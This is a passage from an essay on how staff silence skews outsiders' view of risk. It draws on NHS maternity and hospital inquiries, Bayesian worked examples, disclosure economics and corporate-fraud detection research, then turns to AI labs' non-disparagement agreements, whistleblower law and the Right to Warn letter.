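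According to Thirlwall, managers did not have to decide who was right. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for suspicions that a health worker has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it and the person raising it was unsure. They could decline to act only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record why they thought so.

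The protocol reduces the harm from missing a real danger but increases the harm from a false accusation, because the first step would probably be to move the accused person away from patients. That trade-off seems reasonable when babies may be dying, provided the move is temporary and an independent investigation follows quickly. It would be harder to justify for a vague worry about quality.

If the expert panel is right about the deaths, the consultants gave a useful warning but the wrong explanation. The panel also criticised the care in the consultants' own unit. On the panel's account, the doctors spoke up about a colleague while failings in their unit's care went unreported, and an investigation confined to their allegation could have missed those failings.

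### Nottingham's maternity services

On 24 June 2026 Donna Ockenden, a senior midwife, published her review of maternity and neonatal care at Nottingham University Hospitals, the largest maternity review in NHS history. It covered more than 2,500 family cases, mostly from 2012 to 2025. Her reviewers also met more than 830 staff, according to the review's *Final Report of the Independent Review*. They found hundreds of cases of potentially avoidable harm, including cases involving 444 mothers and 76 newborn babies, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Donna Ockenden’s independent review of maternity services at Nottingham University Hospitals*.

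Managers at Nottingham City Hospital had a written warning about the maternity unit in 2016. A workplace psychologist reviewed the unit between December 2015 and March 2016, and the resulting report praised the staff's commitment but raised concerns. The BBC obtained the unpublished report and described its warning signs about staffing pressures and culture in *NHS report told of maternity problems before inquiry*. The report was dated 30 March 2016, days before the stillbirth of Harriet Hawkins, whose case eventually led to the Ockenden review. Ockenden told the BBC that many concerns were already known when Harriet died.

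Staff raised concerns again in November 2018, when midwives wrote to the trust's leaders about dangerous staff shortages. An inquest into the death of Wynter Andrews, a baby who died in September 2019, later heard about the letter. The CQC rated the maternity services "inadequate" in 2020, so by then the public had an official warning but did not know the scale of the harm.

Bereaved families did the most to reveal the problems in Nottingham. Coates-Walker and Mills (2026), in *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)*, credit a small group of them with forcing action. An earlier regional review lost the families' confidence, and NHS England replaced it with Ockenden's in June 2022.

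*Nottingham Maternity Review Exposes Systemic Failure*, a summary by the maternity charity Mama Academy, reports that many of the staff who gave evidence feared raising concerns, though many did so anyway. More than 40% had seen or experienced bullying, and only 11% felt there were enough staff for the workload. These percentages may not describe the whole workforce, because staff who came forward may have had worse experiences than those who did not.

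Ockenden also found poor incident reporting and a "normalisation of deviance", according to EMJ's *Ockenden Report Exposes ‘Systemic Failings’ of Maternity Services*. The phrase describes how people gradually come to treat unsafe practice as normal, and a midwife who no longer sees a practice as unsafe has no reason to report it.

### How often was it really silence?

People in all four hospitals spoke up, some repeatedly and in writing. The table lists an early warning from each case, although problems may have started well before then.

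| Hospital | Early warning inside | Outside investigation | What helped to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 1990: anaesthetist's letter | 1995: review by two experts | A child's death after colleagues had objected |
| Mid Staffordshire | January 2007: surgeons' review | March 2008: regulator's investigation | Death statistics and complaints from relatives |
| Chester | Mid-2015: consultants' suspicions | May 2017: executives meet police | Persistent consultants |
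| Nottingham | March 2016: psychologist's review | June 2022: national review | Campaigning by bereaved families |

The delays ranged from just over a year to about six years. Staff had therefore reported much of the missing information and gone unheeded, so calling all of it "employee silence" would wrongly blame them. But before 2018, a parent in Chester could not have known whether the doctors had no suspicions, had kept them private or had taken them to the board.

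But the inquiries do not show that most staff speak up. An inquiry can find that "staff raised concerns" because one person persisted, even if fifty colleagues saw the same problem and kept quiet. Bolsin and Donnelly stood out because so few others did what they did. At Chester, the consultants may have first held back and then gone unheard, if the families' lawyers are right that they waited months before pressing the executives.

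Ignoring warnings can also make staff less likely to speak up later, as Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts. Nurses who saw colleagues threaten Donnelly had a reason to keep their next concern to themselves, as did doctors who heard that the Chester consultants had to meet with the nurse they suspected.

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of an unheeded warning, because it often leaves a letter, minutes or a consultant's report that a court or journalist may obtain years later, as the BBC did in Nottingham. They have no such records of a concern that nobody raised. Safer ways to speak up might bring out these unspoken concerns, but the Bristol and Chester doctors had already told their managers. They needed someone with the power to act who did not answer to those managers.

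### Does the pattern persist?

On 30 June 2026, six days after Ockenden's report, Baroness Amos published her national investigation of maternity and neonatal care at 12 trusts. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Baroness Amos’ final report sets out recommendations for reform* reports that she found harm and cultural problems that had persisted despite years of warnings, and that women at every trust described being dismissed. The charity Baby Lifeline lists among her main findings that services too often do not hear or believe women and families who raise concerns. Amos considered the problems systemic, not particular to a few hospitals.

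Amos counted 748 recommendations on NHS maternity and neonatal care over the previous decade, as GB News' *NHS maternity report uncovers 'deeply distressing' failings as mothers suffer 'tragic' outcomes* reported when she released her initial findings. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Written Closing Submission of Department of Health and Social Care* (2025), the health department accepted that it had failed to learn from past incidents and that too little had come of earlier recommendations. Paula Sussex, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, similarly said in *Ombudsman comments on Nottingham University Hospitals NHS trust review* that reviews had identified the same failures for years without lasting improvement.

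These findings are good evidence that patients still struggle to make hospitals listen, but weaker evidence about staff, whose concerns were not Amos's main subject. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* records evidence from Rob Behrens, a former ombudsman, about two other maternity scandals, in East Kent and in Shrewsbury and Telford. In his view, staff there felt that their leaders did not respect their work, and staff welfare and culture came behind productivity and finance.

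Amos's investigation also cannot show how common the problem is. Her team did not formally assess each trust's performance, according to HSJ's *Baroness Amos publishes initial maternity review report*. Gloucestershire Hospitals, one of the 12 trusts, describes the local reports as snapshots without ratings in *National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation Report published* (2026). The reports also don't allow a comparison with earlier years, so the findings could look like this even if hospitals now listen more than they did in 2001.

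### What inquiries leave out

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so a hospital where a manager heard a warning and fixed the fault before anyone was harmed will rarely get one. Four inquiries into hospitals where managers failed to act are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens. They can show how a warning fails to lead to action, and the repetition across different hospitals and decades makes it less likely that each case was an isolated failure.

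The surviving evidence may also make staff look more vocal than they were. Inquiries rely on documents, and people who wrote warnings left more documents than people who said nothing. Witnesses who know that patients died have reasons to remember objecting, and managers have reasons to remember those objections as vague. Emails and minutes from the time are more reliable than either side's memory, but they leave out anything nobody wrote down.

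Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer too. Readers of an inquiry report see the crucial letter on its own and already know what happened. The executive who received it may have had a dozen other complaints that week, some more alarming. In Chester, even what happened is disputed, and Thirlwall herself said nobody would ever know for sure how many lives different decisions could have saved, as Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*.

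Nobody counts the hospitals where similar warnings were wrong. One such case, that of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, became famous only because a court convicted her of murdering patients. The case against her drew on how often she had been on duty when patients died or collapsed. Another court acquitted her in 2010. Suspicions that colleagues looked into privately and dropped leave no comparable public record.

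To estimate how far to trust such warnings, we would need to sample them from many hospitals, including those where nothing bad happened, and check how each one turned out. Thirlwall's inquiry sent questionnaires to all other English trusts with maternity and neonatal units. The Nuffield Trust's *Report for the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2025) analyses responses from 120 of them, a much broader group than the hospitals that have had scandals. But the answers came from the trusts, which cannot report concerns that never reached them and may not volunteer those they dismissed.

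## How does silence bias an outsider's estimate of risk?

An outsider who has heard no warning from a lab's staff can reasonably worry a little less, because staff who knew of a serious danger might have said so. How much less depends on how likely they were to speak. Outsiders who overestimate that likelihood fall into selection bias, which arises when what people observe differs systematically from what they don't. Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that when people have social reasons not to share evidence against a belief, the evidence in circulation is probably lopsided, and anyone who holds the belief should be less sure of it.

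### Ten insiders and no warning

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious hazard. Ten employees would see the hazard if it existed, none of them ever raises a false alarm, and none has said anything in public. (The numbers are only for illustration, and the 20% is not an estimate for any real lab.)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the hazard exists despite the silence:

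probability of hazard after silence = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

Here p is the outsiders' prior of 20%, and s is the chance that all ten employees would stay silent about a real hazard. The term 1 − p stands for the labs with no hazard, where everybody is silent because there is nothing to report. If each employee would speak with probability r, independently of the others, then s = (1 − r)¹⁰.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs, 200 have the hazard. If r is 0.3, somebody speaks at about 194 of those 200. That leaves 6 hazardous labs among about 806 silent ones, so the chance that a silent lab has the hazard is about 0.7%. If r is only 0.02, nobody speaks at about 163 of the 200, and about 17% of the 963 silent labs have the hazard.

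If r is 0.3, silence is strongly reassuring. If r is 0.02, silence is hardly any evidence at all, because it lowers an outsider's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 17%. An outsider who assumes 0.3 when the truth is 0.02 will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 24.

"Speaking" in this example means that the warning reaches the public. The doctors at Chester warned their managers and even their board, but parents heard nothing, so for parents the doctors count as silent. If 30% of staff would tell a manager about a hazard, but only one in fifteen of those warnings would reach the public, r is 0.02. An outsider who knows that a lab's staff are frank with each other could easily use 0.3 by mistake.

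### Why shared causes of silence matter

So far each employee has decided independently whether to speak. Now suppose there is an even chance that something, such as a strict contract, silences all ten employees at a lab, and that otherwise each speaks with probability 0.3. Of the 200 hazardous labs, 100 are silenced this way. At about 3 of the other 100, all ten employees choose to keep quiet. So 103 of the 903 silent labs are hazardous, or about 11%.

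Each employee in this example speaks with probability 0.15, averaged over the two possibilities. If ten employees each spoke independently with that probability, the outsider's estimate of the remaining risk would be 4.7%. The shared gag more than doubles that estimate, even though the average willingness to speak is the same.

| What outsiders assume about the ten employees | Chance that all ten stay silent about a real hazard | Probability of hazard after silence |
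|---|---|---|
| Each speaks with probability 0.3, independently | 3% | 0.7% |
| Each speaks with probability 0.15, independently | 20% | 4.7% |
| Even chance that all are gagged; otherwise 0.3 each | 51% | 11% |
| Each speaks with probability 0.02, independently | 82% | 17% |

A shared cause of silence also limits how much outsiders can learn from a larger staff. If 100 employees would see a hazard and each would independently speak up with probability 0.02, their silence lowers the probability of the hazard from 20% to about 3%. If there is also an even chance that a gag silences everyone, the probability can't fall below 11%, however many people work there.

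Shared causes other than contracts can also keep employees silent. A story about a colleague who objected and then missed a promotion can discourage a whole department from speaking up, and so can one manager's temper. Most of the silent employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had coworkers who were also uncomfortable raising the same problem. Such employees do not decide independently whether to speak, so anyone who reasons that "somebody among so many would have said something" is probably too confident.

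Not knowing r has a similar effect, even without a gag. If an outsider thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.02, the correct risk estimate is about 10%, but using the average, 0.16, gives only about 4%. This estimate is too low because ten employees are much more likely to all stay silent where people rarely speak, so their silence is evidence for the lower rate.

### How counts can rank labs in the wrong order

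Outsiders often compare labs by the number of problems that have come to light. But that number depends on the reporting rate, the share of real problems that somebody reports, as well as on the number of problems:

reported problems = real problems × reporting rate

Suppose one lab has 10 problems and a reporting rate of 50%, so outsiders hear of 5. Another has 30 problems and a reporting rate of 10%, so outsiders hear of 3. The second lab looks safer despite having three times as many problems, because its reporting rate is only one-fifth of the first lab's. In general, the lab with more problems looks safer whenever its reporting rate is lower by a larger factor than its problem count is higher.

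The mix of reported problems can also mislead. If a lab has 20 minor problems and 4 serious ones, and staff disclose half of the minor ones but are too afraid to disclose more than 1 of the serious ones, outsiders see 11 problems. Only 1 of those, or 9%, is serious, although the true share is 17%. Outsiders would overestimate the serious share if staff took risks to report serious dangers but didn't bother to report small ones. Nobody has measured which pattern is more common in AI labs.

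### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in hospitals in the early 1990s. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors, but those units had more on record.

Trained investigators, working separately from her, looked for errors over six months. They checked patients' charts and visited the units every day, and they also collected confidential written reports. They counted preventable drug errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so, and the rates ran from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Meanwhile Edmondson sent a survey to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Across the eight units, the error rate had a correlation of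 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with ratings of the unit's performance. (A correlation of 1 would have meant that the units came in exactly the same order on both measures.)

Either the better-led units made more mistakes or their staff were more willing to reveal them. Edmondson preferred the second explanation, and how the errors were found supports her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions showed no relationship with the unit qualities she tested. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey, watched the units at work and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking came close to the order of the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

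In the open units, managers talked about their own mistakes with staff, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). A nurse in a stricter unit recalled being made "to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

With only eight units, chance could produce a gap as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.31. When Edmondson asked staff directly how willing people were to report errors, their answers had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. She also accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that became known, so the study doesn't establish that the open units were safer. But it suggests that recorded errors are a poor way to rank hospital units, even when trained investigators review the charts every day. Outsiders who compare AI labs usually have no investigators doing similar checks.

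### Why suspicion does not fill the gap

An outsider could try to correct for silence by assuming the worst, and two economists gave reasons in 1981 to think this would work. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. Buyers know that the seller knows the number. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

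Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can reveal or conceal several pieces of data about a product. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". But his proof assumes that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding data. He noted that a salesman might have more or fewer pieces of data than the buyer can check, and left that case for others.

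Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would change their company's share price but not its earnings. One reason is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, give a simple version, in which investors are unsure whether a firm has learned anything about the prospects of a product it is developing. A manager with good news announces it. A manager with bad news says nothing and looks the same as one with no news.

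An invented example shows how silence can protect a lab with bad results. Suppose there are twelve labs and a safety test scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Nine labs have run the test and three have not. Outsiders know these numbers but not which labs ran it. Labs that scored above 33 publish, and the others stay silent. On average, six labs are then silent. Three never ran the test, and their models would score 50 on average. The other three scored below 33, averaging about 17. The best guess for any silent lab is therefore about 33, midway between the two averages. Labs that scored below 33 look safer if they stay silent, and labs that scored above 33 look safer if they publish, so none of them has a reason to switch.

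The outsiders in this example are as suspicious as the evidence justifies, and their guess is correct for the six silent labs taken together. But they think too well of the three labs that are hiding bad results and too badly of the three that have nothing to hide, and more suspicion would make the second error worse.

Outsiders can avoid this problem when they know that information exists. If they knew that all twelve labs had run the test, they would take a lab's silence as a sign of a bad result, as buyers do with Grossman's apple seller. Because METR was allowed to announce its review of Anthropic's report in advance, outsiders could know to expect it. A marked redaction partly helps, since it shows that something was withheld. When an omission is unmarked, outsiders can't tell whether there was anything to withhold, which is the problem Dye described.

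Hummel and colleagues also predict that a manager who only wants the highest share price will disclose moderately bad news and withhold the worst, whereas one whose interests are close to those of investors will disclose extremely bad news but not the moderate kind. The researchers wrote that nobody had yet tested this prediction. If it holds for AI labs, a report full of minor embarrassments is reassuring only to readers who already believe the lab shares their interests.

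The argument for assuming the worst is even weaker when applied to employees. Grossman's seller earns more by revealing good news, but a researcher whose tests found nothing alarming usually gains nothing by publishing the results. The researcher may also have signed an NDA that covers reassuring results as well as worrying ones. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a researcher's silence that the results were bad.

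Real people are often not suspicious enough of silence, even in the simple case. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which some participants held private information and could choose whether to disclose it to others. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback about the withheld information. Outsiders rarely get such feedback about AI labs, and when they do it may come years later.

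### How much corporate fraud stays hidden?

To measure how much normally goes unseen, researchers need a group of organisations that suddenly come under much closer inspection. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American audit firms, created such a group. Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States. After the scandal, all its clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) also viewed them with suspicion.

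Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment, a change that affects only some groups and so lets researchers estimate its effect. They studied 2,757 American companies with assets above $750 million, 353 of which had been Andersen clients. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct, because the misconduct began before anyone expected the scrutiny.

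They then divided the rate of exposed misconduct at the other companies by the rate at the former Andersen clients. If, say, 3% of the former clients turned out to have committed fraud, and investigators caught 1% of the other companies, then normal scrutiny catches about a third of what close scrutiny would find. They did this for four kinds of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
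|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Misconduct in enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is that 33% of corporate fraud is normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They base this on the first two rows, because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct. Using all four rows gives 38%, with an interval from 30% to 49%. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says the companies under special scrutiny had three times as much detected fraud as the rest.

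One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients. Dyck and colleagues think this unlikely, since no auditor finds everything. If some fraud stayed hidden even under close inspection, the normal detection rate is lower than their estimate of a third, so that estimate is an upper limit.

The other assumption is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse. If they had been, some of the difference would come from more fraud rather than better detection, and a third would no longer be an upper limit. The evidence for this assumption is fairly good. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients never looked more prone to fraud than other companies. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the suspicion had faded, they found no significant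 difference.

However, Andersen had more clients in industries such as utilities, communications and transport, and fewer in banking. The researchers left out one industry at a time and judged the results substantially unchanged. That holds for corrected accounts, where the estimate stays between 31% and 37%, but not for fraud that auditors helped to expose. Without communications and transport companies, that estimate doubles to 59% and is no longer statistically different from full detection. With 21 cases in the whole sample, a few companies can change the estimate a lot.

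"Fraud" is also a loose word for what they counted. The lawsuits were settled before any court had decided whether the companies had intended to deceive, and a company can correct its accounts without having committed fraud. New auditors afraid of missing the next Enron may have insisted on corrections that others would have let pass, which would make normal detection look worse than it is.

In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. The researchers divided this share by the estimated detection rate, 0.33, to estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, detected or not, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

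Outsiders would like to do the same division for AI labs, but they can't reuse the one-third figure. It covers fraud exposed by any route, not only by staff who speak up, and it applies to financial accounts, which outside auditors check every year and short sellers have a reason to attack. AI labs face fewer such checks, so I expect a smaller share of their safety problems to come to light, though nobody has measured it.

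### Setting bounds when the reporting rate is unknown

An outsider who doesn't know the reporting rate can still work out bounds, a range that must contain the true number of problems if the stated assumptions hold. Suppose it seems safe to assume that staff report between 10% and 50% of real problems. A lab with 5 reported problems then has between 10 (5 ÷ 0.5) and 50 (5 ÷ 0.1). A lab with 3 has between 6 and 30.

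These ranges overlap so much that the outsider can't tell which lab has more problems, whereas the simple count gave the wrong answer. The ranges contain the true figures from the earlier example, 10 and 30. In practice they should be a little wider, because luck also affects the count when there are so few reports.

The same approach works for the ten silent employees. If r is between 0.02 and 0.3, and each employee decides independently whether to speak, the probability of a hazard is between 0.7% and 17%. An outsider who assumes nothing about r can say only that the probability is between zero and 20%. Silence can't raise it above the initial 20% because the example allows no false alarms.

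Wide bounds can be enough for a decision. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%, an outsider whose range is 0.7% to 17% should want it, whatever the true value of r. If it is worth adopting only above 5%, the decision depends on how freely staff speak, which is then worth investigating.

An independent audit can narrow the range. If auditors find 20 problems at a lab and staff had already reported 5 of them, the reporting rate is about 25%. But this estimate holds only if the problems auditors find resemble the ones they miss. Problems that are easy for auditors to find may also be easy for staff to report, in which case the true rate is below 25%.

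### When the bias runs towards too much alarm

In most of the examples so far, silence makes a lab look safer than it is, but this depends on assuming that staff hold back bad news and that every warning is correct. Without those assumptions, outsiders can end up too worried.

Silence can also hide good news. A columnist in the Illinois Times describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had, but the fall got little news coverage. Joshi's argument applies here too, because pressure against sharing reassuring evidence skews the remaining evidence toward pessimism. At an AI lab, a test that finds nothing wrong makes a poor news story, and a researcher who thinks colleagues exaggerate the danger may prefer not to say so.

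False alarms matter even more. Suppose each of the ten employees has a 30% chance of speaking about a real hazard, and a 5% chance of raising a mistaken alarm at a lab without one. If outsiders learn only that at least one employee has given a warning, the probability of a hazard rises from 20% to only 38%. If they learn that exactly one has spoken, and that the other nine were free to, the probability falls from 20% to about 9%. The silence of the nine outweighs the single warning because a real hazard would have produced three warnings on average.

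That conclusion reverses if the other nine were not free to speak. Their silence then carries no information, and the single warning raises the probability to 60%. Outsiders need to know what contracts and culture allow everyone else to say in order to interpret a lone whistleblower's warning.

Counts of reported problems can also cause alarm when a lab is improving. A lab might start with 30 problems, of which its staff report 10%. Over the next year it fixes most of them and persuades staff to speak up, so it ends with 10 problems, of which staff report 50%. The number of reported problems rises from 3 to 5 while the real number falls by two-thirds. Managers who expect the public to see the higher number as a sign of decline have a reason not to encourage reports.

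## What keeps AI lab staff from speaking?

To interpret silence from a lab, outsiders need to know whether its staff were free to speak. Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees were not free to criticise the company or to tell anyone about this restriction.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI labs pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn, or "vest", over several years and normally keep when they leave. On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed what departing OpenAI staff had to sign to keep theirs. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she wrote that the agreement banned them from ever criticising the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

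According to Vox's follow-up reporting, OpenAI's termination papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release contained the ban on criticism. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI also controlled who could take part in the sales it organised for holders of its equity. Its shares did not trade on any exchange, so anyone excluded from those sales could hold valuable equity but be unable to sell it.

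*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign in 2024 and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, did sign, and wrote publicly in May 2024 that his only reason was to avoid losing his vested equity. His account is the most direct evidence that the threat of losing equity worked, because it comes from someone who gave in to it.

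Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing this should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that contained such a power. Even if OpenAI never used the power, the threat of losing equity could still keep people from speaking.

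On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It was releasing a majority of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release left out agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Outsiders had no good way to tell who was still under a ban, because a person under one might not be allowed to say so.

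The press coverage explains this change better than the open letter from lab staff, which *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) credits. The letter appeared in June, after OpenAI had already backed down.

In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the company had made staff give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers and get consent before passing confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from stopping people from reporting possible violations to the agency. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, when Wilson and colleagues described it. If the allegation is right, the contracts were worse than a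 ban on criticism, because they kept information from officials as well as from the public.

The documents and Altman's apology show that OpenAI made the threat, and Hilton's account shows that it changed at least one person's behaviour. Nobody has counted how many others it silenced, or established whether they could have told outsiders anything new about safety.

### What other labs' contracts allow

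Google DeepMind's staff also signed a non-disparagement agreement that lasts for life. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiles Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. Liguori resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company publicly despite the agreement. She said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but the risk of a lawsuit was "different". In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticise it after leaving.

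A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting it because the company could change its mind, though a lawsuit would now be embarrassing. Liguori's dispute was about the military use of Google's products, not a failed safety test, but the clause covered criticism of either kind.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Its current safety policy includes a commitment consistent with that.

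Meta, by contrast, used an arbitration clause in Sarah Wynn-Williams's contract to stop the former director of public policy at Facebook from promoting her critical book about the company. Transformer reports that when she appeared on stage in London with the writer Cory Doctorow, she gestured to him to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook. She worked outside Meta's AI division, but her case may discourage the company's AI researchers from speaking.

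Staff can risk losing money by criticizing a lab even if no clause in their contracts mentions criticism. Transformer notes that OpenAI employs most of its staff "at will", which in American law means it can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. Protections for vested equity don't cover the equity an engineer would earn over the next three years. This pressure applies mainly to current staff, who also have the most recent information.

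### Dangerous but lawful

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. It doesn't protect workers who report a serious risk to public safety that breaks no law.

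Suppose an engineer in California learns that a model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and that her lab plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not protect her when she reports it. But if the lab had told investors it would never release such a model, she could report a possible fraud, and federal securities law might protect her.

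The OpenAI complaint made this kind of argument. According to Wilson and colleagues, it argued that the company misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. They point out the odd result that staff at a lab that made no safety commitments would have no such protection, however dangerous its models were.

Other laws do not reliably fill the gap. Forty-four states limit dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute that their employer broke. American workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety have whistleblower laws written for their industries, but AI workers had no such federal law when Wilson and colleagues wrote. California's newer AI law protects some reports of catastrophic danger, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower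 Protections*).

New York, however, protects workers who report a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law has since the 1990s covered reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Under either law, a worker would still have to connect the concern to a recognisable danger. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst interviewed by Transformer, doubts that a law about public health would clearly cover a risk as unfamiliar as that from highly persuasive AI systems.

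The gap in legal protection clearly exists, but there is less evidence that it keeps people quiet. Few engineers are likely to have read the Labor Code. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee had not known of any government channels and believed that using them would have breached confidentiality agreements. A possibly mistaken belief about a contract held that person back. The limits of the statutes probably matter most to people who consult a lawyer and hear that their protection is uncertain.

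### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

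- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets
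- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board's new safety committee. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. By then, OpenAI had largely given up the practice addressed in the first request. Its hotline partly met the second, but reports went to the company rather than a regulator. The fourth request was the most far-reaching because it would let employees decide that the other processes had failed and then publish confidential material.

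Six of the letter's thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is good evidence that they feared consequences even for signing a letter that disclosed no secrets, but it isn't evidence that they were hiding a particular danger. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and signed under his own name, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers.

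### Divided projects and approval of papers

Some staff have little to report because their company has not let them see much. In July 2025 the Financial Times described OpenAI's practice of "tenting", in which only selected employees could know about a sensitive project. During work on the model later released as o1, staff had to check that a colleague was inside the tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI was worried about spying and about rivals copying its models.

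Tenting reduces the number of possible witnesses. In the earlier example of ten employees who would each report a hazard with probability 0.3, their silence lowered the estimated risk from 20% to 0.7%. If only two employees could see the hazard, their silence would lower the estimate only to about 11%. Fewer witnesses are also easier to identify, so each may be less willing to speak. Tenting is well documented at OpenAI, but its effect on safety reports is only an inference.

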